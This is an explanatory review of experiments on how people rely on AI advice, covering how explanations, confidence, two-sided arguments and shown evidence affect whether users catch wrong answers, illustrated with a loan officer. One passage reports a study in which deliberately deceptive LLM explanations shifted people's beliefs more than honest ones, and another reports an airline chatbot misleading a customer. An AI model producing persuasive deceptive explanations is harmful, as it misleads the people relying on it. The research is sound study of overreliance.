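People agreed with the model's wrong suggestions much more often as the biographies got harder, with or without highlights. Even on the easiest biographies, they chose the wrong profession more often when the model suggested it. They seemed unaware that difficulty affected them. Among the 91 who answered an optional survey, ratings of how much they had thought about the suggestion did not differ significantly between easy and hard biographies.

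*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment with 34 people. Participants identified objects in noisy images, first alone and then with a model's answer displayed. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes to estimate how much mental effort each image required. On demanding images, participants' odds of keeping a right answer instead of adopting the model's wrong one were about a tenth of those on easier images.

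Participants were no more likely to accept right advice on the demanding images, so they had become worse at judging when to defer to the model, rather than simply deferring more often. People with the model's help were more accurate than either people or the model alone on the easier images, even without an explanation, but less accurate than the model alone on the demanding ones.

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, conclude that people who are very unsure of a decision "have little choice but to rely" on the recommendation. They also describe interviews in which airline pilots said they would not trust an AI system blindly, but rejected having to review every recommendation. Reviewing an answer that comes without an explanation can mean making the whole decision again. A loan officer would have to work through the bakery's accounts to check a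 one-line refusal, so the system would save no time.

The models in the biography and image experiments chose a label from a short list and were not generative.

### Confidence before the advice arrives

Some people defer more readily than others on the same task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in generative AI. They could then request a plan written by GPT-4 and use as much of it as they liked.

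Participants asked the AI for a plan for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in their confidence in the AI multiplied the odds that they asked for one by about five, while the same increase in self-confidence divided those odds by about five. Many people who requested a plan changed little of it. Of their plans, 53% were more than 80% similar to the AI's on a measure of textual similarity.

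The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans written by people who requested advice and 30% of those written by people who declined it. Those who declined may have been better planners, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without advice. This time, the AI's plan was missing three steps. People who received it included 18% of the missing steps, and those who worked alone included 25%.

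The advice still helped overall. Plans made with it covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans made without it. Participants became more confident in the AI after receiving a plan with three steps missing. Omissions are hard to notice in any format because nothing on the page is wrong. If the system gave the loan officer a list of five risks and left out a sixth, the officer might be less likely to think of the sixth than if there were no list.

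### Advice in an organisation's name

The bank chose the system and put it on the officer's screen, which might suggest that someone had already checked it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI advice that users reasonably take as coming from an organisation, such as a hospital's assistant or an airline's chatbot. They found few direct studies of such systems and describe the effect of a branded interface on users' judgment as understudied. The bank's name may plausibly make the officer less likely to check the system's answers, but the review offers no direct test of this.

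The review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking. If a bank's staff follow a wrong recommendation, that alone doesn't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. The distinction matters because many people in Kim and colleagues' experiment who got a wrong answer without an explanation had doubts but followed it anyway.

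Organisations often rely on a general warning that the system can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues report that such a warning made no difference to whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. They also point out that the same organisation may be advertising the system as reliable.

A warning may not protect the organisation either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the airline's website gave the correct information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

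### Aversion and appreciation

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a 2015 study of algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms clearly outperformed human judgment. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, and follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that they do this with little or no insight into how the algorithm works. But *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites evidence that people reject algorithms they see as black boxes, so opacity can lead to either response.

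Two large reviews found that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the context. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people prefer AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the context and was changing quickly.

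A loan application could produce both reactions, because the officer might welcome the system's calculations but want a person to judge the bakery's owner. These reviews cover attitudes as well as behaviour, and someone who prefers a human adviser may still follow the AI when no human is available. Theta's users had no other adviser. In the 2015 study, seeing the algorithm make a mistake put people off, but Theta's users never had that experience because they received no feedback.

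## When does an explanation help people catch a wrong answer?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Researchers had hoped that sound reasons would persuade people and unsound ones would make them doubt the answer. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME showed how this could work, using an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. LIME's explanation highlighted the snow in the background, revealing that the classifier had learned to detect snow.

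An explanation can help people catch a wrong answer when it gives an obviously bad reason, such as snow as a reason to call an animal a wolf. Wrong advice about a loan usually comes with better reasons. Thin margins and a debt due in spring are relevant to the bakery's application whether or not the bank should lend to it, so the officer can't catch a wrong recommendation by looking for an obviously bad reason.

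In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI's help. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised, so each could make up for the other's mistakes. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate than the answer alone did. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites this study and four others as evidence that explanations had done little to reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help still made worse decisions on average than they would have without it. The paper attributes this to people's habit of deciding by quick rules of thumb.

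### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the AI's work by reading the passage themselves or by studying the summary and explanation. Vasconcelos points out that both methods were equally hard, so people unsurprisingly accepted the AI's answer.

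A rough calculation shows how this could affect the loan officer:

value of checking = chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error

Suppose the system is wrong in 20% of cases, and each uncaught error later gives the officer an hour of extra work. A check that always reveals the error would save an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes of later work, so the officer would gain time if the check took one minute but not if it took half an hour. If the check reveals only a quarter of errors, the average saving falls to 3 minutes. The officer may consider only the extra work, although a bad decision could do far more harm to the bank or the bakery.

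Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, proposes a more general hypothesis that an explanation helps a person decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze lets a person check the solution. A list of the inputs that influenced a model usually doesn't, because the model can draw a wrong conclusion from relevant inputs. On this view, an explanation could be perfectly faithful and still not help people catch errors, while an unfaithful one could help if it pointed to decisive evidence. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't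 allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

### Visual puzzles

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI's answer. Participants could change their answer after each stage, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

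| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly, by 0.2 points, without improving their accuracy, which could still have risen much further. Participants scored 49.8%, and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time in earlier tests, so they were probably still rejecting many right answers. But by the time they saw the explanation, they had answered the same puzzle twice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds again.

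The second experiment avoided the repeated answers. One hundred people, in five groups of 20, each solved ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. People were right 24.6% of the time without the AI, 53.5% with its answer alone, 55.0% with a heatmap and 57.0% with a text explanation. When they saw the probability the AI gave to each option, they were right 60.5% of the time, about the same as the AI's own 60%.

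The two groups differed more in how often they recovered from the AI's errors. Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers from the AI. People with text explanations found the right answer in 16.2% of these cases (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for people who saw probabilities. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were so small. The paper reports a significant difference in recovery across all conditions, but that test doesn't compare these two groups directly.

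Text explanations produced the lowest error recovery of any group, yet accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with the bare answer. With six right answers and four wrong ones, the sum is:

accuracy = 0.6 × share of right answers followed + 0.4 × error recovery

People who saw text explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers. People who saw only the AI's answer had an accuracy of 53.5% and recovered from more than 16.2% of its errors, so they must have followed at most 78% of its right answers. Text explanations therefore improved accuracy slightly because people agreed with the AI more often when it was right, even though they caught fewer of its errors.

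The groups also differed in more than the display. Claude 3.7 supplied the answers that came with text, while a different model supplied those that came with heatmaps and probabilities. The researchers chose puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six and wrong on four. Some of the gap in error recovery may be because one model's mistakes were easier to spot or one group's puzzles were easier.

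Cohen and colleagues later softened their argument. The full title of their first version included the claim that explanations "fail to improve" performance. In its statistical tests, they also treated a simulated policy as another group of participants, although the policy reused the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities. They gave the revised version a more neutral title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and used the policy only as a benchmark.

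### Law-school questions

The third experiment supports the softer argument, because explanations helped a great deal. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten four-option LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI's answers, and again six of the ten were right.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
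| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made people more likely to agree with right answers and to recover from wrong ones. People who saw the explanations were also more accurate than the AI alone (72.5% against 60%).

That advantage depends on how often the AI is right. If people followed the same 89.2% of right answers and recovered from the same 47.5% of errors with a better system, they would match a system of accuracy p when:

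p = 0.892 × p + 0.475 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 81%. Above that, they would do better to follow every answer. In practice, people would probably behave differently with a more accurate system.

The accuracy result is strong for such a small experiment, but the error recovery result is less certain. The first version of the paper reports the same test statistic for both results, which may be a copying error. Recovery rose from 22 of 80 cases to 38.

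Cohen and colleagues think the explanations helped because they were in the same form as the problem. A reader can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. That may be part of the reason, but the heatmaps were visual too, and they raised accuracy on the puzzles by only 1.5 points. A heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the model's answer, but not whether the chosen panel completes the pattern.

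The content of the explanations may matter more than their form. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to describe, in one or two sentences for each of the four options, what the option said and how it related to the argument. When the AI chose wrongly, a reader who doubted its choice could therefore compare it with the alternatives, including the right answer. The expert-written explanations came from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, who took explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation guide and wrote their own for the wrong options, matching the guide's tone and brevity. When the AI was wrong, the expert-written explanation had therefore been written to resemble one for a right answer, which may be why it helped less.

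### Making the explanation more persuasive

Explanations of predictions about people's lives give the reader less to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked half of their 320 participants to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half to predict whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. Participants saw a table of facts about each person, such as a student's weekly study time and number of absences, and GPT-4o's prediction.

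In each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The predictions were the same in every group, and the three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading level. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose significantly only with neutral explanations, although the researchers had expected it to rise steadily with persuasiveness. Reliance tapered off when the explanations became extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. People also took much longer to answer after reading those explanations.

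People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance came from people following wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation. It would explain how reliance could rise without improving accuracy, even though the model was right about 70% of the time.

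One of the students was 17, studied five to ten hours a week, had missed two classes and had never failed one. An explanation could cite these facts as reasons to expect a pass, and a participant could confirm each one in the table, but the student might still have failed. Similarly, the loan officer could confirm that the bakery's margins are thin and still not know whether it would repay the loan.

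A false explanation can also be more convincing than a true one, so people can't judge whether an explanation is true by how convincing it is. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written explanations to 589 people in an experiment on misinformation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations were designed to mislead, so the result may not apply to a system that gets a loan decision wrong by accident.

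### Choosing which innovations to reject

People in most of these experiments worked on puzzles or old data. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied real submissions to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In this field experiment, 228 screeners decided which of 48 submissions should go on to the next round. Seventy-two of the screeners were MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers, whom the researchers counted as experts.

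The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 alone, and a recommendation from GPT-4 with its reasons. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission with either kind of AI help than without it.

Seeing GPT-4's reasons made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow it on subjective criteria, which depend on opinion. The reasons made little difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. The pattern was similar for experts and other screeners.

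Screeners who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4 when it recommended rejection on objective grounds, especially if they saw its reasons. They may have found faults by looking more closely, or they may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence.

These results measure agreement with GPT-4, so they don't show whether screeners made better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions any further.

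Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a 2026 version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led screeners to reject more submissions that an independent panel of experts thought should advance. The two versions disagree about whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, but neither found that adding reasons improved decisions.

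Nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded, so a screener who disagreed with the expert panel on a subjective criterion wasn't necessarily wrong. But the results show that a plausible argument can move people towards rejection on questions where they have little to check it against.

### Whose decision is it?

An explanation can affect how carefully people check a recommendation even if they never examine the explanation's argument. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. All received recommendations from a conventional predictive model, and 102 also saw SHAP scores for the features that had influenced each one. The researchers counted how often people gave up a right judgment to follow a wrong recommendation, and how often they corrected a wrong judgment by following a right one.

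The researchers found that people who thought the system's reasoning was clear were less likely to abandon a right judgment, other things being equal. But these people also tended to think the system was more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and people with those beliefs abandoned right judgments more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected their own mistakes.

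The second belief could matter in a bank. If the system gives four paragraphs of reasons for refusing the bakery a loan, the officer may start to see the refusal as the system's decision and feel less need to justify it. An officer who expects to defend the decision in person has more reason to check the accounts.

However, the experiment doesn't establish this chain of causes. The researchers randomly assigned the SHAP scores but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the 12 decisions. People who often followed the system might have rated it as more competent afterwards to make sense of their choices. The model was also so accurate that the researchers had to alter its input data to produce errors. They made these errors fairly easy to identify, so natural errors might be harder to catch.

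*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked where people looked, which gives more direct evidence about checking. When given explanations, people looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were deciding on, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of their own checking. However, the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

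### Why ratings are weak evidence

Participants in the nurse-scheduling experiment liked the explanations, and several said that explanations made them trust the AI more and feel more willing to act on its advice. However, how often they accepted its advice did not change significantly.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues found that people's ratings of a system did not predict how well they performed with it. They also found that results from a substitute task, such as predicting the AI's answer, did not carry over to real decisions made with its help. An explanation that helps someone predict a model's answer may therefore not help them judge whether that answer is right.

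Ratings are weak evidence partly because people give them without knowing which answers were wrong. If the officer reads a clear but mistaken argument for refusing the bakery and doesn't notice the mistake, the officer will probably rate the argument as clear and helpful. The rating may be higher if the argument makes the mistake harder to notice.

Comparing one rating with another raises a related problem. In the nurse-scheduling experiment, people who thought the system explained itself well also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. Both ratings came from the same people, so a general liking for the system could produce the correlation without affecting their decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people found a written account more convincing than SHAP scores alone in 93% of cases. The written accounts greatly improved people's understanding of the model's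 reasoning but did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

People's ratings of a display can still match how well they perform with it. In both of Cohen and colleagues' experiments with separate groups, people made the best decisions with the display they rated highest, which was probabilities for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5's explanations for the law questions. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues called trust, confidence and clarity poor predictors of performance, but these two experiments don't support a claim that strong. Ratings matched performance less reliably among the lower-rated displays. On the law questions, people gave probabilities a slightly higher trust rating than expert explanations (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5), although they were right less often with probabilities. Differences in trust were not statistically significant in either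 experiment. To find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers have to include some wrong answers and count how many of them people catch.

### Testing the verification hypothesis

If the hypothesis is right, an explanation should help people catch errors when it makes the answer easy to check. Otherwise, it should mostly affect how often people agree with the system.

| Task | What the explanation let people check | Effect |
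|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Whether the path reached the exit | Less overreliance when checking was easy |
| Law-school questions | Each option against the argument | More right answers followed, probably more errors caught |
| Visual puzzles, text | A verbal description against the shapes | Slightly higher accuracy, lowest error recovery |
| Income and school results | The facts cited, but not the outcome | More reliance, no gain in accuracy |
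| Car prices | Which features counted, but not the true price | Opposing effects on wrong advice |
| Innovations, objective criteria | Facts in the submission | No clear change in agreement |
| Innovations, subjective criteria | Very little | More agreement with the AI |

The overall pattern fits the hypothesis. The results for contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment also fit, since a contradiction is easy to spot and people accepted fewer of the wrong answers that came with one. The hypothesis also accounts for some differences within a single task. Expert-written and AI-written explanations both concerned law-school questions, but only the AI's explanations directly compared the options.

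The puzzles are harder to classify. Claude's explanation could in principle be checked, since a patient reader could have compared its description with the shapes and found the mistake. The hypothesis fits this result only if it also accounts for the effort of checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed. But if researchers can say that any failed explanation took too much effort to check, no result could count against the hypothesis.

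Most entries in the table's middle column are judgments made after the results were known. Only the maze experiments deliberately varied how hard it was to check the answer. A fairer test would have one group rate how easy each explanation is to check, or time how long checking takes, before a second group uses the explanations to make decisions. If the second group caught as many errors with the hard-to-check explanations as with the easy ones, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

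Even with the best explanations in these experiments, people missed many errors. Those who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations failed to find the right answer in 52.5% of the cases where ChatGPT-5 was wrong, although everything they needed was on the screen. People who can compare the options may still reason about them incorrectly.

Explanations can also raise accuracy without helping anyone catch an error, as the fuller displays did in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment. A bank that counted only correct decisions might conclude that its staff had become better at checking the system, when they had just become more willing to follow it.

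The loan officer's task contains both kinds of question. If the explanation gives the bakery's debt as £400,000 and cites a page of the accounts, the officer can check that page and see that the figure is £40,000. The officer can't look up whether the bakery will repay a new loan, but can check the figures behind that forecast and question its assumptions. A more convincing argument for refusal would not make the forecast any easier to verify.

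## Does it help to show arguments on both sides, or the evidence itself?

When the loan officer asks why the bank should refuse the bakery, the system writes reasons for refusing. If it had recommended approval, it would have written reasons for approving. The officer gets a case for the recommendation whether it is right or wrong, so a good case is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

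The system could also give the officer reasons against its own recommendation, such as the bakery's long trading history and full order book, or show the evidence itself, such as the page of the accounts that lists the debt. In 2023 Miller combined these ideas in a proposal called "evaluative AI". *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as decision support that provides evidence for and against each possible outcome and does not recommend one. ChatGPT-5's explanations of the law-school questions came close to this because they covered all four options, but they accompanied a recommended answer. Most of the experiments on two-sided arguments and evidence also kept the recommendation, so they test only parts of Miller's proposal.

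### Both sides of a factual claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two-sided arguments help people check facts. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard to judge because their writers, working from Wikipedia articles, had tried to fool people.

One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by search software, and a third saw GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation. A fourth group saw two paragraphs by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, but not GPT-3.5's own verdict. The last group saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the explanation. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

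| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Showing arguments on both sides instead of the explanation raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in those cases, but lowered it by 14 points when GPT-3.5 was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

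Given that gain and that loss, two-sided arguments lead to more correct decisions than one-sided explanations only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right more often than that, so one-sided explanations gave better results overall. In 100 claims, switching to two-sided arguments would add about 5 correct decisions where the model was wrong and lose about 11 where it was right.

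That trade-off could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A bank, for example, probably loses much more on a loan that fails than on a sound customer it turns away. Counterarguments might therefore be worth showing when the system recommends lending, but not when it recommends refusal.

Participants also wrote down how they had decided. With two-sided arguments, they most often chose the side that seemed stronger (42% of cases). In another 27%, both paragraphs had led to the same answer. For example, both paragraphs about a false claim concerning the "only" original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* mentioned more than one sled. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that a claim was true when the researchers had asked it to argue the opposite. A newer model would probably argue the wrong side more competently, and readers would lose this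 clue.

GPT-3.5 could also make a weak side look strong by inventing a fact. Given the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, it wrote one paragraph repeating the claim and another giving his true rank, fifth. Someone who didn't follow baseball had no way to choose between them.

### Hard science problems

Some readers can follow an explanation but can't work out the answer themselves. To find such readers, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant saw eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

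There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers, while the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. The fourth saw a justification of the answer, and the fifth saw reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups from the question and the answer alone.

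| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgments | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

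In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, and the most when they saw a one-sided justification. With the answer alone, people accepted right answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 15 points with the summary, 16 with the justification, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. The trace and the two-sided arguments also tied on accuracy. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

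The paper's introduction describes traces and justifications as increasing false trust compared with the bare answer, but the bare answer scored worst on that measure. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, it equals:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

For the bare answer, false trust is 54.2 ÷ (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%. People with the trace accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people with the bare answer, but their false trust was lower because they accepted more right ones. A bank that wants to know how often its staff follow wrong advice needs the second column of figures. In that column, only the one-sided justification did worse than the bare answer, by 3.8 points.

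All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between the bare answer and the two-sided format is about seven judgments, which chance could easily produce. The difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is more credible, because Si and colleagues also found that adding the other side made people accept fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones.

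The results would change with a more accurate model, as they did in the fact-checking experiment. If R1 were right 80% of the time and people kept accepting its answers at the same rates, they would judge 69% of answers correctly with the trace, 68% with the justification and 65% with arguments on both sides.

The two-sided format seemed to suit people with some knowledge. When participants thought they could solve a problem given time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with the bare answer. When they couldn't solve it at all, they did slightly better with the trace than with two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw the bare answer were right 80.0% of the time and those who saw both sides 61.5%. Perhaps the counterarguments made some of them doubt what they knew, though these subgroups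 are small.

### What a counterargument contains

One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 argued against the answer by listing mistakes that someone could make in such a calculation, such as forgetting a factor of one half or mishandling a substitution, but R1's solution had no mistakes. The same kind of list could be given for a wrong answer, so it can make a reader more doubtful without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

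For the bakery, a counterargument of this kind would be that the system may have misread the debt, which is true of every application. A useful counterargument would be that page 4 of the accounts gives the debt as £40,000, not £400,000. A model asked for objections may miss this one and write several plausible ones instead.

Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided ones and 56.5% of the traces. Yet V3 had written the justifications without seeing R1's reasoning. R1 had produced the traces while working towards its answers, though they may be imperfect records of its computation.

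### Evidence on the same screen

Warren and colleagues tested what people do when they can read the evidence for themselves, in an experiment that also appears as a chapter in Sun's thesis. Each of the 208 participants saw a small open-weight model's verdicts on eight factual claims, four of them wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and could click to read two documents that the model had used, which appeared on the same screen without the names of their sources.

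Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People separated right verdicts from wrong ones far better than the participants in the science experiment did, but their choice was easier because they only had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Someone with doubts could decline the verdict without deciding whether the claim was true. A loan officer can sometimes ask for more documents, but eventually has to approve or reject the loan.

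The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people have access to evidence. But the results don't rule out a modest effect. Use of wrong verdicts was 4 points higher when the verdict was explained, close to the 4.6-point rise that Kim and colleagues found for explanations without sources. The experiment also doesn't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them.

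The study does show that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. Explanations replaced some of this reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

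People could also check the explanation against the documents shown alongside it. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document's headline denied that a professor had said this, but the explanation of the model's uncertainty quoted words from the headline as if they agreed with the claim. Anyone who read the headline could see the mistake. One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

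The researchers left out source names so that participants wouldn't rely on a source's reputation, although reputation is often a sensible guide. Participants looked for other signs of reliability instead. Some found a passage more credible because it contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

### Two assessments from one model

A system can also break its advice into parts. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, half the participants saw GPT-5.1's overall advice and two partial assessments, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. The researchers expected people to become more careful when the two assessments conflicted.

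When the assessments disagreed, showing them barely changed how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 46.2% of the time with the assessments hidden and 46.7% with them visible. Showing the assessments made a difference only when they agreed. Visible agreement raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

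In this experiment, the overall advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, but participants couldn't know this. In ordinary use, advice might well be more accurate when the assessments agree, and following it more often would then be reasonable. The result for wrong advice is also based on only eight car listings in which the assessments agreed and eight in which they didn't.

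However, even when agreement between assessments is informative, people may give it too much weight. Both assessments come from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. If the bank's system assesses the bakery's accounts and its business plan separately and recommends refusal both times, the two recommendations are not fully independent. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

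### Linking each claim to its basis

People who work with generative systems often want to see where an answer came from. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues showed 12 customer-service experts answers with extra information, and the experts found sources and alternative answers useful. But an ordinary citation may point to a whole document, leaving the reader to find the relevant line.

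*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and matches each with evidence from scientific papers. It also marks claims without support and lists points from the papers that the answer omits. In a test, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for another.

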